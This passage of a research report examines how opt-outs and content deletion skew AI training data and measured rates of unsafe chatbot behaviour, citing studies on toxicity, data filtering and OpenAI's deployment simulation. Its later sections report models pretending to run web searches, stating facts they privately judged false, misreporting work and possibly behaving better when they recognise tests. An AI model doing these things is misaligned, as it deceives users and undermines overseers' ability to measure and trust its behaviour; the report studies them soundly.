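| Abusive and hateful tweets (Founta, 2018) | 39% | 61% |
| Hate speech (Toraman, 2022) | 72% | 82% |
| Tweets about the MeToo movement (Gautam, 2020) | 78% | 78% |
| Accounts posting about stocks (Cresci, 2019) | 36% | 77% |
| Accounts posting about US midterm elections (Yang, 2020) | 0% | 87% |

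The difference varies widely by subject. In the MeToo dataset, the closest to sexual abuse, harmful tweets survived as often as the others. Nearly two thirds of the stock-market bots, the nearest equivalent to fraud, had gone. None of the datasets covers self-harm or health misinformation.

Selective deletion changes the proportion of abusive tweets in a dataset. In August and September 2019, Menini and colleagues retrieved 12,357 of the 31,985 abusive tweets in the Founta dataset (39%) and 37,091 of the 67,814 other tweets (55%). The abusive share therefore fell from 32% to 25%. The later rehydration, which used a somewhat different version of the dataset, also recovered 39% of the abusive tweets, so most of the loss of abusive tweets probably occurred within the first two years.

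A researcher can correct the share of abusive tweets because dataset creators usually publish each tweet's label along with its ID. If 39% of the abusive tweets and 55% of the others remain, weighting each remaining abusive tweet about 1.4 times as heavily as the others restores the original proportions. The correction works fully only if the abusive tweets that remain resemble those that disappeared, which would make the data missing at random (MAR) given the label.

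*Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions* (Küpfer, 2024) suggests that the violent tweets that remain available do not represent the full set originally collected. Küpfer tried to retrieve 215,923 tweets from around the 2020 US presidential election that an earlier researcher had classified as violent. In November 2022, only 35,552 (16.5%) were still available. Word and hashtag frequencies differed between random samples of the original and surviving tweets, though mentions of other users did not differ detectably. Weighting by label could not have corrected the difference, since all the tweets had the same label. The number of violent tweets over time also followed a different curve in the surviving set, especially in early January 2021.

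Küpfer also compared 16 political science datasets. An average of 36% of the tweets remained in the six datasets on sensitive subjects such as hate speech, compared with 78% in the other ten. Datasets of different ages and subjects are harder to compare than tweets within one dataset, but the gap is in the same direction.

More than half of the missing violent tweets disappeared because Twitter suspended the users who posted them. In the other cases, users deleted the tweet, restricted their account to followers or closed it. The remaining tweets are therefore ones that Twitter's moderators missed or tolerated and that users left public. A training set built from them may contain too little blatant abuse. Assenmacher and colleagues suggest that some harmful tweets remain because they were too subtle for Twitter to detect, but do not establish how the loss affects trained models.

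Moderation can also skew the political balance of the data that remains. Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, found that the surviving tweets in controversial datasets lean towards one political side, which can hide the other side's arguments. He cites earlier work which found that after Twitter changed its rules on hate speech, it removed 44% of the content it had previously censored but left on the platform.

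It is unclear whether abuse disappears faster than the replies that counter it. *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (2020) raises this question because opponents often report each other's accounts for breaking the rules, but it could not answer it because its data did not show whether a user or Twitter had removed an account. If moderators remove many replies by mistake, or people delete their replies once the abuse is gone, researchers would lose both sides of the exchange.

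Between the two rounds of rehydration, 11,859 abusive-language tweets disappeared and 5,343 reappeared, perhaps because Twitter had reinstated banned users. Two research teams that start from the same list of tweet IDs can therefore test their classifiers on different tweets, and one classifier may score higher because its tweets are easier to classify.

Since 2023, cost has been a further obstacle. Twitter used to let academics download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. In 2023, Assenmacher and colleagues recorded a price of $100 a month for 10,000 tweets. At that rate, retrieving every abusive-language dataset released only as tweet IDs would have cost $4,500 and taken 45 months. Researchers can ask the original collectors for a full copy, but GESIS's *Just Another Day on Twitter* points out that sharing one breaks Twitter's terms. Most of the collectors Assenmacher and colleagues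 contacted shared their data anyway.

### What replaces withheld text

A developer who respects opt-outs can fill the gap with public-domain text, which nobody can withdraw. Common Corpus was the largest public-domain collection for training language models when Arnett and colleagues studied it in 2024. It consists mostly of books and periodicals, most of them from the 18th and 19th centuries, when openly racist and sexist writing was common.

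Arnett and colleagues measured how much of this text is toxic. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 model to score two million passages in nine languages on the scale from 0 to 3 in five categories, which were four kinds of prejudice (race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability) and violence. Generally, fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0 in each prejudice category. At most 3% of passages in any collection received the most severe score.

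These rates are lower than the age of the texts might suggest, but the researchers checked the model against people's ratings of only 15 passages. Both the people and the model ignored slurs when scoring, because the aim was to detect prejudice without reacting to particular words. The study also gives no comparable figures for the modern web pages that such text might replace, so it cannot show whether the replacement makes a corpus more toxic.

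Violence scored highest, but this may be partly because the models mistook reports of violence for threats. Llama 3.1 and the other models tested flagged almost any description of a violent event, though an objective account should score 0. A toxicity classifier designed for web text did worse, giving high scores to passages with many capital letters and flagging words such as "fear" and "army". A developer who used that classifier to filter old newspapers could remove war reporting but keep a politely worded argument for racial hierarchy.

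Old text also cannot replace most of what opt-outs remove. A Victorian newspaper may contain prejudice against Jews or women, and sometimes a contemporary's objection to it, but it contains no reporting on online grooming, cryptocurrency scams or false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Adding such newspapers would restore the size of a corpus but not its coverage of these recent harms.

Arnett and colleagues propose keeping mildly toxic passages and adding a warning, written by Llama 3.1, that explains what is wrong with them. Llama rewrites the most toxic passages to remove the prejudice. When a passage contained nothing but prejudice, Llama sometimes turned it into an argument against the original. Text that counters a harm would then come from a language model instead of a journalist or a victim. Arnett and colleagues tested the classifier that selects the passages, but they did not compare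 models trained with and without the rewritten text.

### Chats that stay available because they look dangerous

Anthropic may use flagged chats even from users who have opted out, which counteracts the loss of harmful text. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use these chats to improve its detection of misuse, including by training models for its safety team. Anthropic's broader notice on model training also lists flagged chats among the sources of training data, without limiting their use to safety tools.

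The exception also affects how long Anthropic keeps chats. King and colleagues found that Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. Anthropic could therefore still count flagged chats for as long as five years after deleting them, but it could not check whether the flags were right.

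Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, states that when the Keep Activity setting is off, Google will not use future chats to improve its AI models unless the user submits feedback. Google still keeps these chats for 72 hours and uses them, with help from human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public. In a list of legal grounds for users in the European Union and the United Kingdom, the notice gives "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example of protection. It does not specify whether those updates can use chats from users who turned the setting off.

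In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out and mentions no exception for flagged ones. The promise does not cover uses other than training. King and colleagues studied the May 2025 policies of six developers and found that all six appeared to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

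Under Google's exception for feedback, a Gemini user who has Keep Activity off but rates an answer may send Google up to the last 24 hours of chats along with the rating. Users who complain about an answer therefore contribute more text than those who leave without giving feedback.

An exception for flagged chats keeps only what the flagging system recognises. Suppose a fraction s of users leave the training setting on, and the system flags a fraction q of the chats of a certain type. If the developer uses flagged chats from everyone and other chats only from consenting users, the probability that a chat of this type remains available is

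```
propensity = s + (1 − s) × q
```

Suppose half of all chats about self-harm are explicit and half are indirect, such as a user asking who would look after his dog. The system flags 90% of the explicit chats but only 10% of the indirect ones, and flagged chats are kept even if the user has opted out of training. If 70% of users leave training on, the data include 97% of explicit chats and 73% of indirect ones, so 57% of the chats in the data are explicit. If only 30% leave it on, the data include 93% of explicit chats and 37% of indirect ones, and the explicit share rises to 72%. As more users opt out, the data depend more on what the system flags. A new classifier trained on them would have few examples of the indirect chats that the old one missed.

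Real classifiers disagree enough for this to matter. For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations, and collected about a million. They ran two toxicity classifiers on the users' messages. Detoxify, an open-source tool, flagged 8.12% and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%, but they agreed on only 3.73%. At least one tool flagged 10.46%. When the researchers read messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic. A company that relied on OpenAI's tool alone would have missed 42% of the messages flagged by at least one tool.

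Both tools probably missed some other toxic messages. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same method, applied to the percentages of messages flagged by each tool and by both, gives 8.12 × 6.05 / 3.73, or about 13% of messages being toxic. This implies that the two tools together missed about a fifth of the toxic messages. The estimate assumes that every flag was right and that the tools miss messages independently. It would be too high if some flags were false alarms, and too low if both tools tend to miss the same subtle messages.

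A flagged collection can also consist mostly of one kind of harm. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual. People who seek out a free, anonymous chatbot may send more such messages than other users, but a classifier trained on a similar collection would have far fewer examples of other harms than of sexual content.

The two largest specialist AI companies have recently moved in different directions on privacy for business customers, who often pay for stricter protection. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for misuse across related conversations without letting staff read them. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns only its category and severity. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI still keeps for review because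 the law requires it to report them. With this system, staff could count suspected fraud attempts but could not study how the fraud worked unless a customer chose to share the text.

Anthropic instead keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days for safety work, on every platform that offers these models. This policy, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, has been in force since 9 June 2026. Business customers can choose zero data retention for earlier models but not for these. Customers who object can stay on an older model, so the conversations available for safety work may underrepresent the organisations with the most sensitive data.

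## Do models trained without opted-out text behave differently?

Models trained without opted-out text score about as well on general tests as models trained with it. They seem to do worse on medicine, on facts from tables and lists, and on spotting false statements written to mislead. These findings come from small models and concern only knowledge. The best evidence on safety behaviour is indirect and comes from experiments in which researchers added toxic text to a model's training data or removed dangerous text from it.

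### Training the same model with and without the text

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained identical models on two versions of FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that scores highest for educational value. For the compliant version, they deleted every page from sites whose robots.txt files, as of January 2025, disallowed any of 11 AI crawlers or crawlers in general. This removed 8% of the tokens. They call the difference in performance between the two models the data compliance gap.

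The sites that lost the most pages were mainly about news, science and technology, and health. But when Fan and colleagues used an automatic tool to sort the documents by topic and format, most categories kept nearly the same share. The exceptions were news articles and science and technology, whose shares fell, and personal blogs, whose share rose.

Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The compliant corpus had enough text to supply that many, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the mix of text, not the amount. A third model trained on the compliant corpus without text from 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out. Excluding them removed about another 4% of the tokens.

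| Test | Full corpus | Compliant corpus | Compliant, without listed news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| Easier school science (ARC-Easy) | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| Elementary science facts (OpenBookQA) | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| 57 academic subjects (MMLU) | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
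| Social situations (Social IQA) | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| Plausible endings (HellaSwag) | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Reported average | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

The compliant model's average is slightly higher only because of Winogrande, a test with two options per question, where guessing would score 50%. Without Winogrande, the full-corpus model has the higher average, 41.4 to 41.1. On the other nine tests, the compliant model scored lower on five, higher on two and the same on two. With one model per corpus, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

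### What the average hides

A loss in one subject barely changes an average over general tests. If opt-outs lowered a model's score by 10 points in three of MMLU's 57 subjects, its MMLU score would fall by about half a point and the average of all ten tests by about 0.05. Some of the tests also can't detect a loss because they are too hard for models of this size. CommonsenseQA offers five answers per question, so guessing scores 20%, and all three models scored between 20% and 21%.

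Fan and colleagues therefore added Pinocchio, a set of factual questions sorted by the kind of knowledge they require. The compliant model did noticeably worse in two categories: facts that Wikipedia presents in tables, lists or databases, and statements that people deliberately altered to mislead a model. They suggest that tables and lists are common in the scientific and biomedical documents that opt-outs remove, and that newspaper articles help a model resist falsified facts.

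The weakness with misleading statements matters for safety because a chatbot that accepts a false claim may repeat it to users. But Pinocchio tests whether a model can judge a claim, not what it would tell someone who believed it. The weakness also didn't extend to political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, where Fan and colleagues found no drop even after they removed all the listed news publishers.

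The result for medicine comes from a version of the experiment that takes less compute. Fan and colleagues finished training copies of a partly trained compliant model on different text, instead of training two models from the beginning. One copy received only compliant text, while others also received opted-out text about news, medicine, or mathematics and science. The researchers did this in a short run of 100 billion tokens, varying the last 10 billion, and a long run of 1.7 trillion, varying the last 100 billion.

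| Final training text | PubMedQA, short run | Health and science claims, short run | PubMedQA, long run | Health and science claims, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant only | 57.4 | 41.5 | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| With opted-out news | 57.2 | 41.3 | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| With opted-out medical text | 57.0 | 42.1 | 63.0 | 46.9 |
| With opted-out maths and science | 56.6 | 41.6 | 61.6 | 45.6 |

In the long training run, medical text raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, by 1.6 points and the score on Pinocchio's health and science claims by 2.4 points. Neither of the other additions changed the PubMedQA score by more than 0.2 points. The mathematics and science text raised the Pinocchio score by 1.1 points, which Fan and colleagues would regard as noise. In the short training run, medical text barely affected either score, so the evidence for a medical gap on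 these tests comes mostly from one run.

The medical result is still the closest to a safety measurement, because some of the questions are about whether a public health claim is true. The opted-out medical sites include WebMD, Healthline and the journals of the American Medical Association. Among the 50 sites with the most text removed, the medical ones held about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science. Medicine may stand out partly because opt-outs removed so much more medical text.

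### Why removing the news changed so little

Removing 1,158 news publishers hardly changed the results, even though journalism was the most obvious loss from opt-outs. The reported average was 42.6, but the ten individual scores average 42.8, the same as for the compliant model that kept the remaining news. Scores on Pinocchio's questions about facts that change over time didn't drop either.

Republication explains part of this. Fan and colleagues searched both corpora for passages about 50 words long that exactly matched text from the *New York Times* website. They found such a passage in 0.354% of documents in the full corpus and 0.267% in the compliant one. Removing the newspaper's site and all other opted-out sites therefore lowered the match rate by only a quarter. In one of the remaining documents, a small website had reprinted a *Times* report on a quantum computing laboratory. In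 another, the entertainment site UNILAD quoted a billionaire's article about conservation.

These matches are an imperfect measure of how much reporting survives. A document counts even if it quotes only one paragraph of an article, but a page that retells the whole story in different words does not. The *Times* may also be a poor guide to the rest of the press, since popular writing has more copies.

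Matches with two other opted-out sites also fell, from 0.702% to 0.637% of documents for Medical Xpress, which covers health research, and from 0.539% to 0.348% for Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Medical Xpress reprints university press releases and news agency stories, so other sites have the same text. The Stack Exchange matches were mostly passages quoted from other sources, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

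The tests may also be a poor measure of what newspapers contribute. Pinocchio's questions about changing facts come from edits to Wikipedia, which summarises much journalism. Adding opted-out news back at the end of training raised the score on these questions by 1.2 points in the short training run and 1.3 in the long one, but adding medical text raised it just as much in the short training run.

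To test knowledge of the news more directly, Fan and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on *Times* articles. The full-corpus model answered 28.9% correctly, the compliant model 27.5% and the model without news 27.3%. Guessing would score 25%. The gap between the first two models is 14 questions, which could be chance. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, answered 91.7% correctly without the articles in its prompt. The 1.5-billion-parameter models knew so little of this material that the experiment could hardly show how much removing text had reduced their knowledge. Fan and colleagues say it is an open question whether the compliance gap is the same in larger models.

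### A large model without a twin

Apertus, the Swiss open model, shows that a developer can apply opt-outs and still train a much larger model. Its 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions were both trained on 15 trillion tokens. According to *Apertus*, the developers ranked websites by how much text they supplied and requested the January 2025 robots.txt files of the top million English domains and the top million in other languages. If a site's file opted out, they deleted the site from every crawl since 2013, but they treated a missing file as permission. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

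The same team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre where it was trained. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report that they kept the rule and extended it to web pages with images. The rule removed about 2% of one collection of such pages. A stricter rule, keeping only sites whose robots.txt files they had on record, would have removed about 96%. The amount of data removed can therefore depend much more on how a developer treats sites with no recorded preference than on how many sites refuse.

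The developers tested the original Apertus on several safety benchmarks after fine-tuning it as a chatbot. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, either asked directly or combined with a jailbreak (wording designed to get around the model's training). RealToxicityPrompts measures toxicity in the model's continuations of a sentence. ToxiGen, as used here, measures how well a model recognises implied toxicity in a text.

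| Model | HarmBench, direct requests (lower is better) | HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks (lower is better) | RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | ToxiGen (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 10.3 | 36.2 | 0.2 | 70.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 16.2 | 39.0 | 0.2 | 80.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 9.7 | 25.1 | 0.4 | 78.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.1 | 12.0 | 0.4 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 42.0 | 0.4 | 84.7 |
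| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7 | 41.6 | 0.5 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.1 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 86.2 |

Apertus rarely produced toxic text and refused direct requests more often than the Llama models did. It was vulnerable to jailbreaks, and the larger version was poor at recognising implied toxicity. None of these results can be attributed to opt-outs, because no version of Apertus was trained on the full corpus for comparison. The developers also removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages, which could by itself make a model worse at recognising toxicity. They chose not to pursue resistance to jailbreaks, since anyone who downloads an open model can undo it. The models in the table also differ in their fine-tuning as well as their corpora.

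These other influences can be large. The two versions of Apertus were trained on nearly the same compliant text, yet their ToxiGen scores differ by 10 points, more than twice the difference between Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Training a second Apertus model with opted-out text included would take a lot of compute, since the main run for the 70-billion-parameter version took about 6 million GPU hours. Fan and colleagues' method would take less. The Apertus developers have published partly trained versions of the model, so other researchers could finish training one copy with opted-out text and another without it, fine-tune both identically, and run the safety tests on each. Neither the Apertus developers nor Fan and colleagues did this, so their results do not show whether excluding opted-out text makes a model more or less safe.

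### What toxic text does to a model

Measuring how sensitive a model is to toxic text in its corpus is another way to judge the likely effect of opt-outs. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of 1-billion-parameter models on C4, a filtered web corpus, plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%, and trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

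They then tried to make the models less toxic by telling them to be respectful, fine-tuning them on example answers, or using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They also used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it generates text. The table gives the toxicity of the models' responses to ToxiGen prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

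| Method applied after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Adding 4chan text to the training data made the untreated model more toxic, but it also made every detoxification method work better. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic again, but they were still less toxic than the steered model trained without 4chan text. Strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering made them only slightly worse.

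Li and colleagues think that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other concepts. With few examples, its internal pattern for toxicity overlaps with patterns for unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those too. They trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the models' internal activity, and the classifiers were more accurate for a model trained with 4chan text. They also cite an earlier finding by Longpre, who led the opt-out audit described above, that filtering out toxic text makes a model worse at identifying toxicity.

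The benefit may not extend to other kinds of safety. On 200 harmful requests with automatically generated jailbreaks, the models trained with and without 4chan text complied about equally often before steering (82% and 80%). After strong steering, the rates were 38.5% and 46%, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

A change as small as opt-outs might cause would have a much smaller effect. Suppose 2% of a corpus is toxic and opt-outs remove 8% of the text, none of it toxic. The toxic share rises to 2.17%. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training on 10% 4chan text raised the untreated model's toxicity by 8.1 points on ToxiGen prompts and 14.9 on RealToxicityPrompts. If the effect is proportional, the rise to 2.17% would add 0.1 to 0.3 points. It may not be proportional, and the experiment did not test what happens when a corpus loses the replies and reports that counter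 abuse, since the amount of C4 text never changed. But the experiment gives little reason to expect that today's opt-outs make models much more toxic.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) takes a less favourable view of toxic training data. Its method estimates how much each training token contributes to toxic output, then suppresses the effect of the most harmful tokens during training. This reduced toxicity up to 10-fold compared with an untreated model and up to 3-fold compared with standard alignment methods such as DPO. The two studies differ on the best way to handle toxic text, but in both, a model's toxicity depended heavily on what it learned from that text.

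Alignment after pretraining can hide such differences without removing them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. They found that the model had learned to bypass its capability to produce toxic text but had not lost it, and a simple change made the model toxic again. Two chatbots trained on different corpora could therefore behave alike on release, then diverge when someone modifies them. This is a greater concern for models that anyone can download.

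### What dangerous text does to a model

Removing text has a much larger effect on what a model knows if the removed text is concentrated on one subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of relevant technical words, or 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase.

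The filtered models scored poorly on questions about the targeted biology, but their general abilities did not decline. They still lacked this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Fan and colleagues removed a similar share of their corpus, and general scores did not decline there either. The general scores in both studies are weak evidence of how filtering affected knowledge of a particular subject.

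The two studies found very different effects on the missing subject because they removed different documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on one subject. Opt-outs remove particular websites, and other sites usually cover the same subject or reprint the same articles. This is consistent with Fan and colleagues finding a gap of about two points in medicine rather than a collapse. The bias formula also predicts a small effect, except where one or two sites hold most of the text, as with a rare disease or a small language.

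O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering can durably remove knowledge but works less well against behaviours such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can learn to be abusive from many kinds of text, but it needs particular documents to learn how a virus spreads. If the same is true of opt-outs, they are more likely to affect what a model knows about a harm than how readily it causes one.

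More recent experiments suggest that small models may understate the effect. *DETER* (2026), a paper on making dangerous knowledge harder to add to a model, summarises 2026 work by Rathi and Radford. They filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that the filtering was more effective in larger models. If losing opted-out text works in the same way, the gap in medicine could be wider in a large model than in Fan and colleagues' small ones. But larger models memorise text more readily, so they may learn more from the remaining copies of opted-out text. The experiments so far do not show which effect is stronger.

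O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. They considered this a weakness of filtering, but the same ability can partly make up for text lost to opt-outs. A chatbot that wasn't trained on a newspaper's report about a false cancer cure can still find and use the report if the newspaper allows search crawlers, as many sites that refuse training do. This doesn't help a model that works offline, or one that doesn't search because it is already confident in a wrong answer.

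## How do opt-outs distort measured rates of unsafe behaviour?

A measured rate of unsafe behaviour is too low if a chatbot fails more often in the conversations that users withhold than in those they leave available, and too high if it fails less often. AI companies do not appear to have published failure rates for withheld conversations, so the size of the error is unknown. Surveys suggest that few users turn off training, but OpenAI's forecasts of how often its models will fail also leave out several other kinds of conversation, and the data it uses to check those forecasts leave out the same kinds.

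### Forecasting failures from old conversations

Developers usually test a new model on prompts that researchers wrote, or that they chose because earlier models handled them badly. Such tests show whether a model can fail, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. To estimate that, OpenAI developed Deployment Simulation, which replays real conversations with a model that the company has not yet released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

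1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep everything that came before each message and discard everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply in place of the old model's.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet, and add any to the list.
4. Have another model grade each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
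5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

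The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If a model fails 10 times per 100,000 replies after release, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. These were the largest for GPT-5.4:

| Behaviour | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Measured after release | Too low by a factor of |
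|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Supporting extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Stating facts it had privately judged false | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |

The nine least accurate estimates for GPT-5.4 were all too low. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Any gap between that result and the real rate had to come from differences between the simulation's software and the real product, and these differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by replaying conversations from when the previous model was in use. The choice of conversations can therefore change a measured rate considerably,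 even when they all come from the same product and the same kind of user.

When the rate of a type of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers improved the simulation and revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the real rates.

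Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of runs in every group of traditional tests. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so developers have good reason to rely more on real conversations. However, opt-outs can bias a sample of real conversations, while they barely affect prompts that researchers write.

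### What a successful forecast cannot show

The ChatGPT conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and traffic from the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. They left out every conversation with an attached file for technical reasons. They acknowledge that their results best represent the remaining conversations, but do not report what share of all traffic these make up.

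The rates used to check the forecasts came from conversations with the same exclusions, so the forecasts could match those rates perfectly and both could still be wrong. Two election polls can agree and both be wrong for the same reason, if the same people refused to answer them.

Suppose the exclusions remove 20% of traffic, and the model fails 10 times per 100,000 replies in the conversations that remain but 50 times per 100,000 in the excluded ones. Out of 100,000 replies, the 80,000 that remain contain 8 failures and the 20,000 excluded ones contain 10. The true rate is 18 per 100,000, or 1.8 times the measured rate of 10, so a forecast of 10 would look perfect against the measured rate but be too low.

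In general, if e is the excluded share of traffic and the model fails k times as often there as in the rest,

```
true rate / measured rate = 1 + e × (k − 1)
```

This is Bethlehem's formula for nonresponse bias, applied to conversations whose probability of being available is either 0 or 1. The table gives the ratio for several values.

| Share of traffic excluded | Fails half as often there | Fails twice as often | Fails 5 times as often | Fails 10 times as often |
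|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.45 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

If opt-outs exclude 20% of traffic, the model would have to fail 3.5 times as often there as in the remaining traffic to cause an error as large as the median forecasting error, a factor of 1.5. If the model never failed in the excluded traffic, the true failure rate would still be 80% of the measured one. But for a rare failure, the true rate could be many times the measured one, which is why worst-case bounds on rare failures are wide.

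The direction of the error probably differs between categories of unsafe behaviour. Users can choose a Temporary Chat for a single conversation, so the choice can depend on the subject. Someone who normally leaves training on may open one to ask about self-harm, and the sample then lacks that conversation but keeps their requests for recipes. The data would then be missing not at random (MNAR), and the measured rate of unsafe answers about self-harm could be too low. Business users probably ask about self-harm less often than consumers do, but they may give the model more long tasks in which it can misreport its work. Excluding business users could therefore make the rate for self-harm too high and the rate for misreported work too low. Without failure rates for the excluded traffic, nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

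Whether an exclusion causes bias also depends on the target population. If the target is consumer use of ChatGPT, leaving out Enterprise and API traffic causes no bias because it is outside that population, but leaving out Temporary Chats and users who opted out of training still does.

Williams and colleagues argue that sampling real conversations makes coverage largely a matter of sample size, since a larger sample will contain more of the situations in which a model fails. This is true only for the kinds of conversation they sample. If a failure occurs only when users attach a file, a sample without attachments will miss it, however large the sample is. Even within the sampled traffic, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

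Opt-outs can make even a comparison between two models misleading, because a new model may improve in the sampled conversations and get worse in the excluded ones. Suppose the old model fails 10 times per 100,000 replies in the sampled conversations and 50 times per 100,000 in the fifth of conversations that are excluded, for a true rate of 18. The new model is better at ordinary questions but worse with attached files, so its rate is 8 in the sampled conversations and 70 in the excluded ones, for a true rate of 20.4. The measured rate falls by 20% while the true rate rises by 13%.

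An increase in opt-outs could also make an unchanged model look safer. Suppose a tenth of conversations are sensitive, and the model fails 50 times per 100,000 replies in those and 5 times per 100,000 in the rest. The true rate is 9.5 per 100,000. If users withhold half of the sensitive conversations and a tenth of the others, the measured rate is 7.6. If they later withhold 80% of the sensitive conversations and 20% of the others, it falls to 6.2. The company might credit this 18% drop to its safety training. Williams and colleagues mention privacy updates among the changes that could alter which conversations are available to replay.

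### A test with conversations that users made public

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay ChatGPT's private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a set of about a million conversations that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, graded the replies in 19 categories, and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT's own traffic.

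The forecasts were rough but informative. About 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the measured rates, for behaviours whose frequencies ranged over four orders of magnitude. The WildChat test also reproduced a failure specific to GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator about as often in the test as in real use, even though the conversations were older than the model.

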